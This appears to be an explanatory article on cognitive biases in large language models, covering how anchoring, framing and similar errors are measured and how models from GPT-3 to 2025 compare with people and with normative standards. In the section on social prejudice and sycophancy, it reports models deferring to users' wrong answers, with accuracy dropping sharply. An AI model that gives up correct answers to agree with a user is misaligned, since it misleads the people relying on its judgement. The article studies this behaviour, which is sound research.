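# Human cognitive biases in large language models and their effect on delegated decisions

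## What is a cognitive bias, and what does it mean for a language model to show one?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated norm, such as the rules of logic or probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term in 1972, and experiments since then have documented many such biases. For example, people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Patients are also more willing to accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent.

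A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer text. Since the first experiments on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, researchers have given such models classic tasks from cognitive psychology, and the models have often made the same errors as people. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that banks and financial technology firms use models in customer service, financial advice and risk assessment. A model's error of judgment can therefore lead to a wrong decision about somebody's loan or pension.

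An error is a bias only if it is systematic. If a hundred people guess the height of a tower and their guesses scatter evenly around the true height, the guesses contain errors but no bias. If most of them guess too low, and another hundred people do the same next week, the guesses are biased. Language models also make mistakes that aren't biases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) describes an earlier study in which many of the models' wrong answers had little to do with the trap in the question. Instead, the models made arithmetic mistakes, or reasoned correctly but then gave a wrong answer.

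### Four norms

The norm decides what counts as an error, and researchers mostly draw on four.

Logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises. If all nurses are hospital staff and some hospital staff smoke, it does not follow that some nurses smoke, however likely that is. Someone who accepts the inference because the conclusion sounds true makes a logical error.

Bayes' rule governs how far evidence should move a belief. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also comes out positive for 8% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, 100 are sick and 90 of those test positive; 9,900 are healthy and 792 of those test positive. So

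P(sick | positive) = 90 / (90 + 792) ≈ 10%.

Answering near 90% means neglecting the base rate, the share of people who had the disease to begin with. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of bias tests for language models, illustrates this error with the same gap, an answer of 90% when the correct answer is 10%.

The usual norm for choices under risk is expected utility. A person who follows it assigns a value *u(x)* to each possible final outcome *x*, weights each value by the outcome's probability *p*, and chooses the option with the highest sum, Σ *p·u(x)*. The theory doesn't specify these values, so a cautious person and a gambler can both satisfy it, as long as each sticks to one set of values.

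The last norm is that equivalent questions should get the same answer. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) that people dispute the definition of rationality but broadly agree that it includes some elementary consistency. This norm is the easiest to apply because two different choices in response to the same facts are enough to show a violation, even if nobody knows the right answer.

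A finding of bias is only as sound as the standard of rationality used to judge the response. One experiment in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested for social proof, the assumption that something is good because others endorse it, in a choice between currencies. A model that follows the crowd there need not be irrational, since the crowd may have reasons that the question leaves out. A further test ruled out that explanation by using a setting in which following others contradicts logical inference. Some psychologists object more broadly that many biases are useful rules of thumb.

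Six biases matter most for decisions that people hand to models:

| Bias | Pattern | What the norm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one, pulls an estimate towards it | The same estimate whatever the irrelevant number |
| Framing effect | The choice changes when the same facts appear in different words, for example as survival or as mortality | The same choice under both wordings |
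| Overconfidence | Stated confidence exceeds the share of answers that are right | Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right |
| Omission bias | Preference for harm through inaction over equal or smaller harm through action | A choice by the amount of harm |
| Status quo bias | Preference for an option because it is the existing one | The same choice whichever option is already in place |
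| Yes–no bias | A tendency to give one of the two answers whatever the wording, so that rewording reverses the decision | "No" to "Should she leave?" if the answer to "Should she stay?" is "yes" |

The norm for omission bias is the most open to dispute. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, and for them preferring harm by omission is a moral view rather than a mistake. Status quo bias is usually explained by loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) connects the two on the grounds that any change means giving something up, and people weigh what they give up more heavily than what they get.

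### One gamble in two wordings

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of questions that separates a taste for risk from a bias. In the gain version a person receives 1,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of winning 1,000 more and a sure 500. In the loss version the person receives 2,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Adding the initial gift to each result gives the sums with which the person ends up:

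| | Gamble | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain version | 50%: 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000; 50%: 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 |
| Loss version | 50%: 2,000 − 0 = 2,000; 50%: 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 |

The outcomes are identical in both versions. Someone who had *W* beforehand chooses between a gamble with expected utility ½*u*(*W* + 1,000) + ½*u*(*W* + 2,000) and a sure option with utility *u*(*W* + 1,500). Under expected utility theory, they will prefer the sure option if each additional sum is worth a little less to them than the one before, and they may prefer the gamble if they like risk. But their preference must be the same in the gain version and the loss version.

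Most people took the sure 500 in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. Bini and colleagues say the same participants answered both questions, but in the 1979 experiment a separate group answered each one. The reversal is therefore a difference between the two groups' majority choices, not between one person's answers.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) explain the pattern by how people see modest sums, as gains and losses rather than as states of total wealth. The reversal follows if each further unit of gain or loss also counts for less than the last. If felt value is roughly the square root of the amount, a sure gain of 500 is worth 22.4 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000 is worth 15.8, so the sure gain is better. For losses, the values are −22.4 and −15.8, so the gamble is better. This calculation leaves out the gift of 1,000 or 2,000, which makes the two versions equal.

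Bini and colleagues gave both versions to four leading models of 2023 and 2024, 100 times each, telling them to treat the two scenarios as completely separate. OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the typical human pair of answers in all 100 runs. Meta's Llama 3 70B chose the sure option in both versions, also in all 100 runs. Newer models have replaced all four, so the result doesn't show how current systems behave, but it does show that the human reversal appeared in some models of that generation and not in others.

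Bini and colleagues score answers as rational only if the model chooses the sure option in both versions, which assumes that a rational agent dislikes risk. A model that gambled both times would be just as consistent, but they would score its answers as "other."

### Behaviour, not mental process

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Fine-tuning on example answers or human ratings of its replies then turns it into an assistant. Developers also train reasoning models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. All these models generate a reply piece by piece from probabilities, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers, so researchers ask each question many times.

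A language model can show a cognitive bias without having a human mental process. Psychologists explain biases in people by limits of attention and memory, or by the pain of a loss. A language model has no money to lose, so a researcher who calls one loss-averse is describing a pattern in its answers. Huang and colleagues define a model's cognitive bias this way, as systematic and reproducible deviation from the correct answer in tasks where that answer can be computed.

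Avena and colleagues devised a puzzle that shows why it is risky to infer how someone reached an answer from the answer alone. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that does not hide the car, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. Many people see no reason to switch. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other. The host opens a door and reveals the sheep the contestant does not want.

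The contestant's own door must then hide either the wanted sheep or the car. If it hides the wanted sheep, the host could only have shown the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host could have shown either sheep and would have picked the ordinary one half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the wanted sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which Avena and colleagues take as a sign that they reproduced the memorised solution to the famous problem. This is a different failure from the poor intuition about chance that misleads people in the original.

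A model's description of its own reasoning is also generated text, so it doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. Bini and colleagues had each model label its reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Answers labeled analytical were more often rational on the questions about preferences, but this doesn't show that the model reasoned analytically.

### Social prejudice and sycophancy

In public debate about AI, "bias" usually means social prejudice, or different treatment by gender, ethnicity or class. The boundary between social prejudice and cognitive bias is not sharp. Huang and colleagues count a stereotyped guess as a cognitive bias when a scene with people from different groups is ambiguous and the right answer is "cannot be determined". They also count the habit of picking whichever option comes first in a list. A narrower use of the term that excludes social prejudice is more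 practical for studying decisions, because an anchor, unlike a prejudice, distorts an estimate regardless of whom it concerns.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, is harder to distinguish from anchoring, because in both cases something in the request pulls the answer towards it. Avena and colleagues added a note to their probability problems in which the user offered a wrong answer as a personal opinion. When the note contained only a wrong number, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 11% relative to their results without the note. It fell by 7% when the note contained a fallacious argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when it contained a wrong answer, with its reasoning, that one of the models had produced earlier.

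Deference to the user could explain that fall, but a plausible argument can also be convincing in itself. The experiment also deliberately combines sycophancy with cognitive bias, because the wrong numbers in the notes were the ones that human intuition tends to produce. A test of anchoring alone needs a number that nobody proposes as the answer, such as the last digits of a file reference.

### Three ways to delegate

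The model can give advice, as when a hospital committee asks it which of two treatments to adopt, reads the recommendation and then votes. The members know that the recommendation is an opinion, and they can look for reasons against it.

A model can also summarise the material that people use to decide. The same committee might get a two-page summary of forty studies, with no recommendation. Any bias would then be in what the summary includes and how it is worded. If it gives the survival rate for one treatment and the mortality rate for the other, it may influence the vote, and a member who has not read the studies may not notice.

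Finally, the model can decide and act, for instance when an insurer lets it approve or refuse claims and its staff look only at complaints. No person can then correct the model's errors before they affect customers, or add errors of their own.

In practice these arrangements overlap. A manager with two hundred recommendations to review in a morning will approve most of them unread, so the model has in effect made those decisions. The term "delegated decision" therefore means a decision that a model either makes or prepares so fully that a person mainly approves it.

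### Three comparisons

The simplest comparison is between the model and the norm. Three of the four models in the gamble departed from the norm, so they showed a bias. A model amplifies a bias if its bias is larger than in some stated comparison, and corrects it if its bias is smaller, so a model can violate the norm badly and still do better than the people it replaces.

When the model decides alone, the comparison that matters is therefore between the model and people on the same task. The gamble results do not settle that comparison. Bini and colleagues call an answer human-like if it matches the most common human answer, which records the direction of the error but not its size. A hundred reversals in a hundred runs look more extreme than a majority of people reversing, but a hundred runs of one model may be closer to one respondent answering a hundred times than to a hundred respondents.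 A model may also show a reversed bias, a reliable shift in the opposite direction to the human one, which comparing only the sizes of the shifts would miss.

Where the model advises or summarises, the relevant test is whether the person decides worse with it than without it. The other two comparisons don't measure this. Suppose an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates by 10 points and a model's by 6. If the model decides in their place, the bias shrinks. If it advises them, they may have seen the number too, and the model's estimate may seem to confirm their own because it leans the same way. Their estimates might end up 7 points off, because the advice moved them closer to the model's, or 12, because it made people more confident. To find out which, an experimenter has to give the advice to some people and withhold it from others.

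## How is bias in a model measured, and when can the result be trusted?

Researchers usually measure a bias in a language model by asking it two versions of the same question, a neutral control and a treatment that adds only the element expected to cause the bias. A systematic difference between the answers shows how much that element changed them.

### The standard test

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) tests for anchoring with questions about budgets. In one example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media. The control version is a single question about the share, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version adds a question before it, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The 87 was randomly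 generated, so it gives no information about the right share.

The experimenter puts each version to the model many times, in separate conversations. The next steps are to average the option numbers for each version, subtract the control mean from the treatment mean, and rescale the difference so that scores from scales of different lengths are comparable. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, writes the resulting bias score as

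s = k · (mean treatment − mean control) / (n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, so *n* − 1 is the largest possible difference. The factor *k* is 1 if the bias would move people's answers up the scale and −1 if it would move them down. The score therefore lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's would.

Suppose the model's mean answer is option 4 (30% of the budget) in the control version and option 6 (50%) after the anchor of 87%. Then s = (6 − 4) / (11 − 1) = 0.2, a shift of one fifth of the scale towards the anchor. If the anchor had been 5%, people's answers would have moved down, so *k* would be −1 and the same two means would give s = −0.2.

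The score also depends on how far the control mean is from the end of the scale. If the control mean is already 9, a high anchor can raise it by at most two options, so the score cannot exceed 0.2 however strongly the anchor influences the model.

Malberg and colleagues divide the difference by the larger of the two answers rather than by the length of the scale. Answers of 6 and 4 then give 0.33, and answers of 3 and 1 give 0.67, although the shift is two options in both cases. Their scores are therefore not comparable with Kraishan's.

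Another measure is how often a model's answer matches the one a bias predicts. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on 220 decision scenarios, written by hand with psychologists, and found a match in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. Such a share has to be compared with the rate expected by chance, which is 50% for a question with two options. Anchoring studies often use an anchoring index, which relates the shift in the answers to the distance between two anchors. Studies of overconfidence need calibration measures, which compare stated confidence with accuracy.

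### A benchmark of 30,000 tests

Malberg and colleagues built their benchmark, a fixed collection of tests, around management decisions. They ranked 188 known biases by how often management publications mention them and took the 30 most mentioned, leaving out duplicates and biases they found no workable test for. For each bias they wrote a control template and a treatment template, with gaps for the details.

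OpenAI's GPT-4o then generated eight manager positions for each of 25 industries and a decision for each position, which gave 200 scenarios. It also filled the gaps in the templates, while a random generator supplied values such as the anchors. The benchmark has five tests for each combination of the 30 biases and 200 scenarios, or 30,000 tests in total.

The team read all 200 scenarios and a random sample of 300 finished tests. Three of the 300 had flaws that could affect the test's logic, which suggests that about 1% of all the tests are faulty. For seven biases, a program also checked whether GPT-4o had followed instructions the test depends on, such as leaving all numbers out of an anchoring scenario. It had followed them in 96.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the bias.

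These checks cover how the gaps in the templates are filled. Whether a template measures its intended bias is a matter of judgement, and the team relied on several rounds of internal review. Such decisions can affect the scores. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a score of 0.33 for conservatism, the tendency to revise a belief too little when new evidence arrives. In the published version the score is 0.17, while GPT-4o's scores for framing and anchoring are unchanged.

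They gave the tests to 20 models from eight developers, all in versions released in 2024. Each model answered each version once, at the setting that removes most of the randomness, so the average over 1,000 tests per bias took the place of repeated sampling. All 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models, and most of the averages were in the human direction:

| Bias | Mean of 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
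|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias (asking for more information than the decision needs) | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Framing effect | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Anchoring | 0.39 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Conservatism | 0.03 | −0.44 | 0.60 |
| Status quo bias | −0.42 | −0.69 | 0.24 |
| Disposition effect (selling assets that have gained value and keeping those that have lost) | −0.69 | −0.95 | −0.10 |

The figures describe models available in 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. They also leave out tests in which a model failed to choose an option. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did this in 33% of the tests, so its low average score may be a poor measure of its judgement.

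### Sign and size

The disposition effect has the largest average in the table in magnitude, and it is negative. Most models tended to sell the asset that had lost value, which is the opposite of what people tend to do. A study that tested only for the human bias would record no bias here, even though the models' choices depended heavily on which asset had gained.

Averaging across models can hide a bias. On conservatism, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 scored 0.60, which means it stuck too closely to its first belief, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.44, which means it gave up its first belief too readily. The mean is 0.03, which looks like no bias and wouldn't help someone choose between those two models.

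Dropping the sign before averaging keeps opposite scores from cancelling out, but it also counts noise as bias. Over all biases and models, the mean score is 0.13 with signs and 0.36 without. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked options at random, and its mean score was 0.00 with signs and 0.54 without, higher than any model's. Two random answers usually differ, and without signs the differences can't cancel out. A study therefore needs both figures for each model and each bias separately, and it should average repeated answers to an item before dropping the sign.

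Even the direction of a measured bias can be uncertain. Kraishan gave seven newer models 30 of the benchmark's items to test whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Anchoring was again in the human direction, at 0.16, but the framing effect averaged −0.34, whereas Malberg and colleagues had found 0.41. Kraishan suggests that the newer models, the repeated sampling or the selection of items might explain the difference.

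The scoring might also explain the apparent reversal. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, but takes *k* from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. If *k* was not adjusted for the new order, a human-like shift would appear reversed. The positive score for anchoring is evidence against a simple flip of every sign, but settling the question would require rescoring the raw answers.

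### Is the added element really irrelevant?

A difference between a model's treatment and control answers is an error only if the element changed between the two versions should not affect the answer. Some tests in the benchmark don't meet this condition.

In the test for loss aversion, the model chooses between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning *λa* and losing *a*. The average result of the gamble is

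½ · λa − ½ · a = (λ − 1)a / 2

which is larger than *a* only if *λ* is above 3. The preprint requires only that *λ* is above 2. With *λ* = 2.5 the gamble yields 0.75*a* on average, so the sure gain is the better choice, yet a model that takes it gets a positive score for loss aversion. Even with a higher *λ*, expected utility theory allows a cautious person to take the sure gain. The two versions of this test differ only in the order of the options, so the score shows how firmly a model prefers certainty and can't by itself show a bias.

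The test for risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks once a safety measure is in place, has a similar weakness. Its treatment version states that a new regulation has reduced the risk, which is a good reason to be more willing to take it. The anchoring test is less open to this objection, but a model might still treat "more than 87%" as a hint from the person asking.

### Questions from the training data

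A model's pretraining data may include a bias test and its solution. Textbooks and websites discuss Kahneman and Tversky's classic questions at length, and studies of bias in models rely on those questions in some way, as Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) note in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*.

Because of this contamination, a model can appear unbiased by repeating the textbook's correct answer, or appear to share the human bias by repeating the textbook's account of what most people choose. Results on the sheep version of the Monty Hall problem suggest that models can answer from memory instead of reasoning.

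A benchmark that generates its own scenarios reduces the risk that a model has seen the test items in training. The protection is incomplete because Malberg and colleagues modelled their templates on published experiments, including a well-known one about a lost theatre ticket. They have also published the tests, with a request not to train models on them, but a developer who collects text from the web may include them anyway. The newer models in Kraishan's experiment may therefore have seen the items before.

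Researchers can check for contamination by comparing a famous question with a new one that has the same structure but a different story and numbers. If the bias appears in only one version, memorisation is a likely explanation. The sheep puzzle is a stricter check because the memorised answer is wrong for that puzzle.

### Option order and labels

Models can favour an option because of its position or label. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed how much this can matter. It repeated an earlier study that had given models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The repeat used 50,000 scenarios and Llama 2 7B chat, a small Meta model from 2023.

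When Oh and Demberg labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers and Case 2 in 47%. When they changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Its apparent moral preferences, for example between young and old or between passengers and pedestrians, almost entirely reversed.

A model's habit of choosing one label can look like a moral view if the scenarios are unbalanced, and Oh and Demberg found this imbalance in the earlier study. Suppose answering "(B)" saves the older group in 60% of the scenarios. A model that always answers "(B)" will seem to prefer the old, although age played no part in its answers. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions.

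The same problem can affect a bias score, especially in tests where the options change places between control and treatment. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests, so that a preference for one position evens out on average. This doesn't correct for the effects of labels or other details of the wording. Oh and Demberg cite earlier work in which models changed their answers because of typos, which people are known to ignore. Part of any difference between control and treatment may therefore be a reaction to the mere fact that the text changed. A third version of the test with a harmless rewording would show how large that part is.

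Llama 2 7B is small and old, so the size of the effect in this model is weak evidence about current models. But nobody can assume that a newer model is free of the effect without running the same check.

### The language of the prompt

Almost all the evidence comes from English. Grander and colleagues list 15 earlier studies of cognitive biases in models, and 14 of them used English alone. The other study tested two versions of ChatGPT in English, Spanish and Italian, and found that the older version's results differed significantly between languages.

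Grander and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian, languages with very different amounts of text online. Some tasks covered confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes or to interpret evidence as supporting it. Others covered the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The researchers collected 1,521 answers from the models and 507 from people.

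The models did better than people on a task that required deduction from a rule, but they made errors resembling human ones on tasks that invite rules of thumb. The size of these effects varied significantly between languages and between models. Some of the variation between languages may come from the phrasing rather than the language itself, because translating a test also rewords it. Either way, a test in English doesn't establish how a model will behave in a hospital in Haifa that works in Hebrew.

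### Too few items

Asking a model the same question a thousand times measures its bias on that question precisely, but reveals little about the bias in general, because another scenario might produce a different shift. The number of different questions therefore matters more than the number of runs.

Kraishan's experiment made 12,350 calls to the models but used only five items per bias. For loss aversion, the mean score was −0.59, and all seven models showed an effect in the same direction. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 0.03 because the size of the effect varied across the five items, so Kraishan does not count the reversal as established.

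The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. Kraishan's figures imply a standard error of about 0.31 for loss aversion with five items. A hundred items with the same spread would reduce it to about 0.07, and a mean of −0.59 would then be far outside the range expected by chance. Treating each of the thousands of calls as independent would also have produced a tiny standard error, but it would have understated the uncertainty.

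A small difference in bias scores between two models may also be due to chance in training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on the same data three times, changing only the random seed, which determines, for example, the order of the training examples. The bias scores varied a little between runs, slightly more than the models' factual knowledge did.

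### Old human baselines

A researcher needs human answers to the same questions to call a model more or less biased than people, but few studies have them. Of the 15 earlier studies that Grander and colleagues list, only two have their own human baseline. Ten compare the models with established findings from the literature, one reuses data from a previous experiment, and two have no human comparison.

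Established findings from human studies are a poor baseline for judging the size of a model's bias. The participants may have answered decades ago, and their questions may have used different sums of money, options and stories. The procedure may also differ, as it did when the 1979 gambles were repeated with models. If a model shows a larger shift than the original participants did, the cause may be the model or any of these differences.

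Malberg and colleagues compared 20 models with random choice, not with people. The average of 0.39 for anchoring therefore shows that the models moved towards the anchor, but not whether managers would have moved further on the same budget questions.

### What a sound study reports

A reader can judge a claim about bias in a model only if the study reports:

- the full wording of both versions, and the reason why the difference between them should not affect the answer
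- the exact model version, its settings and the language of the prompt
- the formula for the score, including the order of subtraction and the meaning of *k*
- the signed score and its size for each bias and each model, next to the values that random answers would give
- the number of different items as well as the number of runs, with a margin of error that treats the items as the independent observations
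- the share of answers that were missing or unusable
- results with the options in another order, with other labels and after a harmless rewording
- whether the items were public before the model's training, and how the model does on new items with the same structure
- answers from people to the same items in the same language, if the study claims that a model is more or less biased than they are

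## Which human errors do models make, and do newer models make fewer?

Newer models make fewer errors on questions of logic and probability, where the right answer can be computed. The evidence conflicts on questions of preference, such as whether to take a gamble. Two studies of models from 2022 to 2024 found that more capable models made human errors more often.

### Classic problems put to GPT-3

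Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave the largest version of GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology. The best known describes Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

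whatever the description says. Judging the combination likelier than one of its parts is the conjunction error. People commonly make it, and so did GPT-3.

GPT-3 also shared the human error of judging that a small hospital and a large one would have about the same number of days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The small hospital will have more, because proportions vary more in small samples. Although GPT-3 made the conjunction error, it did not neglect the base rate in a problem about a taxi accident. People commonly ignore how many of the city's taxis are of each colour, but GPT-3's answer was roughly correct.

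GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly and made a typical human error on the other six, but small changes to the problems produced errors that people would not make. In one problem, the task is to decide which of four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7, to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, whereas most people choose A and 4. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K, GPT-3 chose A and K. They concluded that famous problems could not show whether the model was reasoning or repeating its training text.

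Researchers gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between pairs of gambles from an existing data set. Only the largest of four GPT-3 versions chose better than chance, and it did worse than people. In a separate analysis of Kahneman and Tversky's paired questions, GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases. It showed a framing effect, preferred guaranteed outcomes to risky ones with a slightly higher average, and gave more weight to the difference between 1% and 2% than to the difference between 41% and 42%.

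### Trick puzzles, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, many people say 10 cents. If the ball costs *b*, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so it costs 5 cents.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, a preprint that they later extended to GPT-4, used 150 new puzzles of this kind. They gave them to OpenAI's models and to about 450 people, each of whom answered a few. They counted an answer as intuitive if it was the wrong answer that the puzzle invites:

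| | Correct | Intuitive error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (a late version, text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models made the intuitive error in fewer than 5% of cases, because they mostly failed to understand the question. The error became common as models became able to follow the puzzles, then almost disappeared in later ones. A low rate of human errors can therefore mean that a model is too weak to understand the question.

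The same happened with 50 questions that contain a false premise, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). The late version of GPT-3 missed the false premise in 72% of cases and people in 64%, while ChatGPT with GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly.

Part of the improvement on the puzzles may come from having seen similar ones. One type of puzzle is "If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets?" After two solved examples, the late version of GPT-3 improved its accuracy on this type from 2% to 92%. The correct answer repeats the duration in the question, so a model can learn the pattern without understanding production rates. Hagendorff and colleagues think it likely that ChatGPT's training included enough similar puzzles to teach it such patterns. They find this explanation less convincing for the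 false-premise questions, which have little in common with each other.

### Forty-five models and eight biases

Knipper and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, the newest from 2025. They filled the gaps in each of 220 scenarios in 25 ways and wrote each result at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with instructions and background facts. This gave 27,500 prompts and, across all models and settings, more than 2.8 million answers. The models answered in free text, and a program inferred each choice from the options mentioned and the tone of the words nearby.

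The two ends of the range they report, 17.8% and 57.3% biased answers, are the averages of single models. The lower figure belongs to OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, and the higher one to the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The rates also differ widely between biases. Averaging the published scores over the five levels of detail gives:

| Bias | Biased answers |
|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 12% |
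| Availability heuristic | 17% |
| Anchoring | 37% |
| Interpretation (reading an ambiguous scene as good or bad) | 39% |
| Prospect theory (avoiding a possible loss at the cost of a better average) | 40% |
| Overattribution (explaining behaviour by character rather than circumstances) | 43% |
| Framing effect | 47% |
| Representativeness (judging likelihood by fit with a stereotype) | 53% |

The bias with the highest rate is measured by a test with a weak standard for what counts as an error. In one example, the prompt describes two people, one in overalls and boots and the other in a dress shirt, and states that one is an electrician and the other a therapist. The test counts choosing the person in the dress shirt as the therapist as biased. But electricians wear overalls to work more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence, and Bayes' rule supports the guess.

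Larger models give fewer biased answers, up to a point. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, measured in parameters, the values that training adjusts. The share of biased answers fell from 57% at 0.5 billion parameters to 31% at 32 billion, and was still 31% at 72 billion. The abstract attributes a 39.5% reduction to larger models, but that number equals the gap between o4-mini and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which differ in much more than size.

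Newer versions did not always do much better. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave biased answers in 40% of cases, and its successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did so in 27%. The rate barely changed between Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (26.5%) and Llama 3.3 70B (26.0%).

More detail in the prompt reduced most biases. The rate of availability bias fell from 28% with the bare question to 13% with detailed instructions, but the rate of overattribution rose from 33% to 48% at the third level of detail. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario. In their abstract, they report this increase as no more than 8.8%, which does not match their averages.

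### Business versions of the classic tests

*A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases, using the classic wording of each test and versions about inventory and other business operations. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Thinks Like Us*, the models showed the human bias in almost half of the experiments. Their answers were fairly consistent between the classic and business versions, which is some evidence that they weren't just repeating memorised answers.

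*AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the publisher INFORMS, lists human errors that ChatGPT made, including overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. ChatGPT avoided base-rate neglect and the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. The copy of the release on Neuroscience News lists two more errors that ChatGPT made, the conjunction error and ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown odds.

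In the classic base-rate question, 1 in 1,000 people have a disease and the test for it has a 5% false-positive rate, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being sick. In the version about phone returns, 1 in 1,000 phones is defective and 5% of returned phones are undamaged. That means 95% of returned phones are damaged, whatever the defect rate. A model that gives the same answer to both versions is therefore not necessarily reasoning well.

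GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical solution but more biased on problems of preference. *AI biases work* (2024), a study of six experiments and 40,000 conversations with popular models, also warns that choosing a more "intelligent" model may not remove biases. Some of the biases it found were the opposite of human ones.

### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues examined this contrast more closely in their study that included the gamble in two wordings. They asked six questions about preferences, judging the answers by expected utility theory, and ten about beliefs, judging the answers by logic and probability. In each of four model families, they compared a large model with a smaller one of the same generation and with an older one. They asked each model every question 100 times. Most of the twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-3.5 Turbo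 dates from 2022. The paper appeared in January 2026 in a working paper series that does not require peer review.

The table counts the questions on which each large model gave human-like or rational answers significantly more than half the time:

| Large model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
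| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

All four models showed ambiguity aversion in every run. A version of the problem that Chen and colleagues used shows why this violates the norm. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If a person judges the bets by their chance of winning, the first choice implies

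P(red) > P(black)

and the second implies

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red).

No set of probabilities satisfies both.

All of the four models except GPT-4 also showed hyperbolic discounting, the pattern of preferring $100 today over $110 tomorrow but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. None of the four gave the human answer on probability weighting, the tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. GPT-4 was rational in 92% of runs, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave answers that were neither rational nor typical of people.

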